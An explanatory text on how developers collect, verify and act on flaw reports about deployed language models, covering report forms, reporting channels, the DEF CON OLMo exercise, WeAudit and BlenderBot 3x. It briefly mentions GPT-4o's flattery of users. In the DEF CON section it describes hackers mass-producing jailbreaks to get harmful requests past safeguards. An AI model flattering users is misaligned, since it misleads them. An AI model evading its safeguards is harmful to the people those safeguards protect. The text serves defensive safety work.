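One of the three most common patterns Potts and Sudhof found was the "confidence trap", in which a model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. Someone who didn't know the capital of Tanzania and asked Alpaca would probably have accepted its wrong answer, Dar es Salaam. Experts can find such errors by checking a random sample of answers, whether or not anyone has complained.

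Harms to people outside the conversation are even less likely to be flagged, because only someone using the model can click the button. Senator Marsha Blackburn, for example, complained to Google about Gemma by letter. Someone who receives a fraudulent email usually can't tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all.

People who misuse a model and get the answer they wanted are more likely to be pleased than to complain. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that, in two public collections of conversations, user messages that led to praise for the model's answer were slightly more toxic than messages chosen at random. A toxic message is not always a harmful request, but the finding is still a reason not to treat a thumbs-up as evidence that an answer was safe. To find successful misuse, a developer has to search the demo's records for harmful requests that the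 model fulfilled.

None of these methods works for private copies of a model, because the developer receives no flags or records from them. Once the weights are public, the demo's flags come only from people who still use the hosted version, and people who plan to misuse the model have good reason to run their own copy.

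## Turning reports into corrections

A thumbs-down shows that a user disliked an answer, but it rarely gives the developer enough information to fix the fault. To fix it, the developer needs a flaw report, a structured account of a repeatable fault with the evidence for it. Someone then has to check the report, decide how serious the fault is, repair it and tell the people it affects.

### The stages of handling a report

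Suppose a visitor to a university's demo reports that the model recommended an adult dose of paracetamol for a small child. A research group of five or six people could divide the work like this:

| Stage | What the team needs | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The whole conversation, the model version, the date, and a way to reach the reporter | A student on a weekly rota, who also confirms receipt |
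| Reproduction | The demo's settings and filter, and enough repeated runs to see how often the fault occurs | A second student, ideally one who did not train the model |
| Severity | Who could be hurt, how badly, and how often people ask such questions | The lead researcher, with advice from a pharmacist |
| Grouping | Earlier reports about doses, medicines or children | The student on the rota |
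| Repair | Examples of the fault, and separate examples for testing the fix | The person who trained the model |
| Notice | The affected versions, the fix, and what users should do | The lead researcher, who also replies to the reporter |

Reproducing a fault takes more care than with ordinary software, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If the model gives the wrong dose in one answer out of ten, 20 runs will miss the fault about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The student should also reword the question and try other medicines, since the visitor may have found one case of a much wider fault. The team can set the demo's filter to block questions about doses on the day it confirms the report, without waiting for a full repair.

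In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know which version of a model the reporter used and how the reporter accessed it, but most forms had a space only for the model's name. Recipients also wanted to know whether the reporter had already made the flaw public, which only two forms covered. Reporters wanted short forms while recipients wanted detailed ones, and the forms had between seven and 53 fields.

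Longpre and colleagues designed a form for reporting flaws, with up to 30 fields, six of them required. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. A "yes" to the last question stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence can itself be a crime. A small team could use a shorter version of this form, since a hosted demo can attach the conversation and the model version automatically.

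### Where people can report in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each take reports about their own systems. The AI Incident Database, which collects cases of harm, takes reports about any system, as does the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps companies deal with software vulnerabilities. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 channels and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. They found little evidence that AI developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same fault, so a careful reporter had to fill in several forms. They built FLARE-AI to send one report to many recipients. It had a working demo by June 2026, but they had not yet measured whether it led to more reports or faster repairs.

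For open-weight models, the obvious place to report a problem is the download page. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, users can report that a model raises an ethical or legal problem, doesn't work, or has some other issue, and the report opens a public discussion on the model's page. *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains that Hugging Face mostly leaves the matter to the user and the model's owner, and intervenes only when necessary. If users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers making it less visible, asking the owner to make it private, or gating it.

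A public discussion page costs a small team nothing, and other users can see the warnings there and add their own examples. But working attacks and people's private information shouldn't be posted publicly, so the team also needs a private address for reports. Few people seem to use these pages to report harm. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sorted 662 discussions about 38 popular models on Hugging Face and found 85 about getting access to a model, 36 about bugs and garbled or otherwise abnormal output, and only four about bias or content moderation. They left out models whose discussions were mostly political or non-technical, which may have lowered the last figure.

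In its use policy for Llama 3, Meta asks people to report problems with the model on GitHub, risky output through a feedback form, and security bugs through a separate channel.

Some people may avoid reporting a flaw because finding it broke the developer's terms. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people who test a system in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Longpre and other researchers published a paper on flaw disclosure in 2025, which Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, describe as a thorough legal and policy overview with a sample process for reporting. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also recommends safe harbours, along with standard report forms and a system of tags that would let Meta, for example, subscribe to every report about Llama 3.3.

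A university can write such a promise into its own terms in a few sentences. This would add the exception for safety research that policies like the one for Code World Model lack. But the promise would not bind anyone else, including the company whose base model the university fine-tuned.

### Judging reports at DEF CON

In August 2024, people at the hacking conference DEF CON in Las Vegas spent two days looking for flaws in Ai2's open model OLMo, with $10,000 in prizes available. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise from the perspective of the judges, who came from Ai2 and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes.

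The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". The judges therefore compared each report with OLMo's model card, a document describing what the model is for and how well it performs. They asked whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the card. A contradiction matters because every language model gives some bad answers. If a card states that a filter stops 95% of harmful requests, one that gets through proves nothing, but 30 out of 100 would disprove the claim. (These numbers are invented.)

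The organisers wrote a card with deliberately unachievable claims to give the hackers plenty to disprove. According to the card, OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, and WildGuard, a separate content filter, prevented harmful uses.

The 495 participants submitted 200 reports and received $7,400. McGregor and colleagues do not say how many reports the judges accepted, but the payments limit how many it could have been. One participant received two payments of $500 and a $1,000 bonus for a whole body of work. If every other payment was $50, the smallest amount mentioned, at most 110 reports earned money. The true number was probably lower, because other participants may also have won $500.

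The judges sent most reports back at the first check. The most common problem was that the hacker had shown one example of a known weakness instead of a systematic flaw. In computer security, one break-in is enough to prove a vulnerability, so many participants had never needed to collect a body of evidence. To keep them interested, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic flaw. Hackers then mass-produced jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get it past the safeguards. By the end of the first day, the judges had stopped paying for single jailbreaks.

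Other difficulties would arise in any programme of this kind:

- Whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on why the user wanted it, or on the laws and customs of the user's country.
- Some reports needed a lawyer or somebody who could tell whether a chemical formula was dangerous.
- In several reports, the hacker's argument did not match the data. The judges could check because the software had recorded every prompt and answer, including the ones that counted against the hacker's claim.
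- Participants had no good tool for marking each answer as safe or unsafe. McGregor and colleagues considered this the most useful thing to add.

While checking the reports, the judges also found a mistake in their own set-up. The system should have returned a fixed refusal when WildGuard detected a harmful request, but it sent the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier. A person who downloads OLMo without WildGuard gets neither the fixed refusal nor the added instruction, so a flaw report has to specify the whole system, not just the model.

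One participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. Ai2's separate guidelines already ruled out this use, but the participants had not seen them. The judges added a warning to the model card. McGregor and colleagues thought this would substantially reduce the risk among responsible users, but they did not measure whether anyone read the warning. The exercise itself corrected only the documentation, though they hoped the reports would help improve later versions of OLMo and WildGuard.

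A small team would struggle to give 200 reports this much attention. It could reduce the work by publishing examples of good reports and listing the few uses it supports instead of promising that the model can do everything. McGregor and colleagues suggest that an organisation that can't judge reports about a particular use, such as medical advice, should consider prohibiting that use.

### Asking other users to check reports

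A team can also ask users to help check its model. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website for this and had 45 students use it to test the image generator Stable Diffusion. In each of their 164 reports, the students had to describe what they had seen, explain why it was harmful and to whom, and say what the pictures would look like if the problem were fixed.

The website could show the results of two prompts side by side. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. About three-quarters of the reports involved a comparison like this. The same feature could help users of a chatbot find unequal treatment that nobody would notice from a single answer, though differences are harder to spot between two long texts than between two pictures.

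Deng and colleagues then paid 84 other people to check the reports. On average, about 80% of those who checked a report could understand why its writer considered the output harmful. This measures how clear the reports were, not whether the checkers agreed with them. The checkers also did not rerun the prompts to find out how often the problem occurred.

When checkers did not understand a report, it was usually because the writing was unclear. But in a few cases everyone on the research team understood the harm and most of the checkers did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came from people in marginalised groups that had few members among the checkers. A team that discarded every low-scoring report could therefore lose some of the most valuable ones. It would be safer to have a researcher read the low-scoring reports.

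### Finding patterns in many reports

Some faults become visible only when somebody looks at many reports together. Dai and colleagues propose a system they call aggregated individual reporting, which has three parts:

1. People affected by an AI system report particular experiences with it.
2. The organisation running the scheme combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves.
3. If the combined reports meet a certain condition, the organisation acts.

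Ordinary flaw disclosure covers the first part but usually handles each report separately. As far as Dai and colleagues knew in June 2026, no public scheme with all three parts was in mainstream use for AI.

Dai and colleagues take the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System in the United States as their model. One report of an illness after a vaccination proves little, since people also fall ill by coincidence. Health officials look for illnesses that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Early in the covid vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of the reports showed that the extra risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that officials could have confirmed this sooner by breaking the reports down by age and sex as they arrived.

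Dai and colleagues contrast this with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaints database. Banks have to answer each complaint, but the researchers knew of no enforcement or legislation resulting from patterns in the complaints. They also suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter helped aggregate users' complaints about GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 by showing OpenAI how many people had the same problem. Less obvious faults would need a proper system for aggregating reports.

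A team with a demo could run a simple version of the scheme. Suppose users reported dangerous medical advice eight times in 40,000 conversations with the old version of its model, and 24 times in the same number with the new version. Users flag only a small share of bad answers, so neither figure shows the true rate. But if the visitors and their reporting habits have stayed much the same, a threefold rise is good evidence that the new version gives such advice more often. The team could decide beforehand to restore the old version while it investigates a rise of this size.

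The team does not know how many conversations people have had with downloaded copies. Twenty-four reports might mean that the new version is worse or just that more people are using it. Such reports can still reveal a fault, but they are little help in estimating how common it is.

### BlenderBot 3x

Meta used feedback from its BlenderBot 3 demo to build an improved chatbot, BlenderBot 3x. In a test by paid crowdworkers, the share of good answers rose from 85.3% to 94.4%, and the share of inappropriate ones fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. Xu and colleagues also tried the new model in the public demo. In 957 conversations, users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of its messages and a thumbs-down to 1.40%, compared with 2.12% and 1.63% for the old model.

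The users' flags could not produce this improvement by themselves. Most messages had no rating, and some ratings came from people who were careless or wanted to teach the chatbot bad habits. Xu and colleagues therefore worked in stages:

1. They collected about 94,000 ratings from users and paid crowdworkers for another 23,000 or so.
2. They used these to train a reward model, a separate program that predicts whether people would call a message good or bad.
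3. The reward model labelled the chatbot's messages from the demo, including those that nobody had rated.
4. They trained the chatbot to make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. At each word of a bad answer, the training program picked another word that the chatbot considered likely and taught it to prefer that one.
5. The new chatbot produced fresh answers, the reward model labelled them, and the researchers trained it again.

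To find out which steps mattered, they tested several methods on a smaller version of the chatbot with three billion parameters:

| Training | Answers the reward model called good | Word overlap with the researchers' reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Users' ratings used directly | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Reward model trained only on users' ratings | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Reward model trained on users' ratings, paid ratings and existing safety data | 90.4% | 17.5 |

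Using the ratings directly brought no significant gain, since one measure rose slightly and the other fell. They became useful once the researchers trained a reward model on them. Paid ratings made the reward model more reliable. It judged 80.7% of test messages correctly when trained on users' ratings alone, 88.8% with paid ratings alone, and 89.2% with paid ratings and filtered user ratings together. The first column of the table probably overstates the last method's performance, because the program that scored the answers had also guided the training. The 94.4% for the full model is better evidence, because people judged the answers.

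To filter out trolls, Xu and colleagues trained a model on part of the users' ratings and had it predict the rest. If a user's ratings disagreed with the predictions too often, they removed all of that user's feedback. Removing it raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. When training the final chatbot, they also discarded the positive examples from users who had produced unsafe content in their conversations. This filtering carries the same danger as WeAudit's checkers, because a user who notices a harm that most people miss will also disagree with the predictions. A team should therefore read some of the feedback it is about to remove.

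Xu and colleagues separately retrained the demo's safety classifier. They measured it with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, here for the messages that the classifier flags as unsafe:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A classifier's F1 score is high only when its precision and recall are both high. With 80% precision and 40% recall, for example, F1 is about 53%. On messages from the demo, retraining raised the classifier's F1 from 51.4% to 98.4%. This comparison is unfair to the old classifier because it had already screened the demo, so any unsafe answers left in the data were ones it had missed. The new classifier did about as well as the old one on three older tests, but on a fourth, made up of deliberately difficult messages, the score fell from 86.2% to 78.7%, so a team should rerun its old tests after every repair.

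General feedback also did little for safety. In the most hostile conversations, the small chatbot gave safe answers 64.2% of the time before training on this feedback and 59.8% after. Xu and colleagues then taught it to change the subject when a conversation became unsafe. With a single stock reply, it gave safe answers 99.4% of the time but used the reply far too often, and the reward model classified only 39.7% of its answers as good. The researchers solved this by varying the reply and adding examples of harmless conversations in which the chatbot should not use it. The share of safe answers stayed above 99%, and the share of good answers returned to 90.4%.

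Many academic teams could apply these steps to a model with three billion parameters, though few could retrain a chatbot with 175 billion. They could also start from Meta's data. Xu and colleagues published more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback, along with a filtered version that excludes every conversation in which the user triggered the safety classifier.

### Copies that never get the correction

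When a team corrects a hosted model, every visitor gets the new version at once, but downloaded copies stay the same until their owners replace them. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) explains that Hugging Face keeps models under version control, so a developer can upload corrected weights to the same page and keep a record of the change. People who download the model afterwards get the corrected weights, but those who already have a copy won't notice the change.

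Models derived from the faulty version can carry the fault too. If somebody has already fine-tuned or compressed that version, correcting the original does not correct the new model, and the new model's users may not know where it came from. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found that models with more downloads tend to have more direct descendants, so a fault in a popular model can spread further. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work how their reporting system should handle faults that spread through fine-tuning.

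No published study appears to measure how long people keep using a faulty version of a language model after a correction. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* offers indirect evidence that users may move on from old models fairly quickly. About half of the site's 1,000 most popular models were replaced by others from one snapshot to the next, a much faster turnover than for ordinary software packages. But a model can drop out of the top 1,000 and still have thousands of users, and those who leave may switch to another developer's model without hearing of the correction.

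A developer could roughly estimate how many people are adopting a corrected version by comparing its downloads with those of the old version in the months after its release. The count would miss everyone who already had the old file, so a survey of registered users would also help.

Users can't learn what has changed from a version number alone. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) compared major versions of the same models, such as v1 and v2, and found that the pointers to the weight files had changed in only 50% of cases. A correction notice should therefore state which files are faulty, what the fault is, how to test for it, and what to do if users can't update. The developer can put the notice at the top of the model's page, email it to people who registered for a gated download, and send it to the makers of the model's most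 popular descendants.

For most faults, it makes more sense to make the corrected version the default and keep the old files available under a clear warning. Deleting the old version would protect some new users but also prevent researchers from repeating earlier experiments.

It is harder to decide when to publish the notice if the fault helps people misuse the model. McGregor and colleagues point out that disclosure warns users but also tells bad actors about flaws that haven't been fixed. The developer of a hosted model can fix the fault before describing it. If people have downloaded the weights, some copies will still have the fault whenever the notice appears, and anyone who wants to exploit it can keep the old version.
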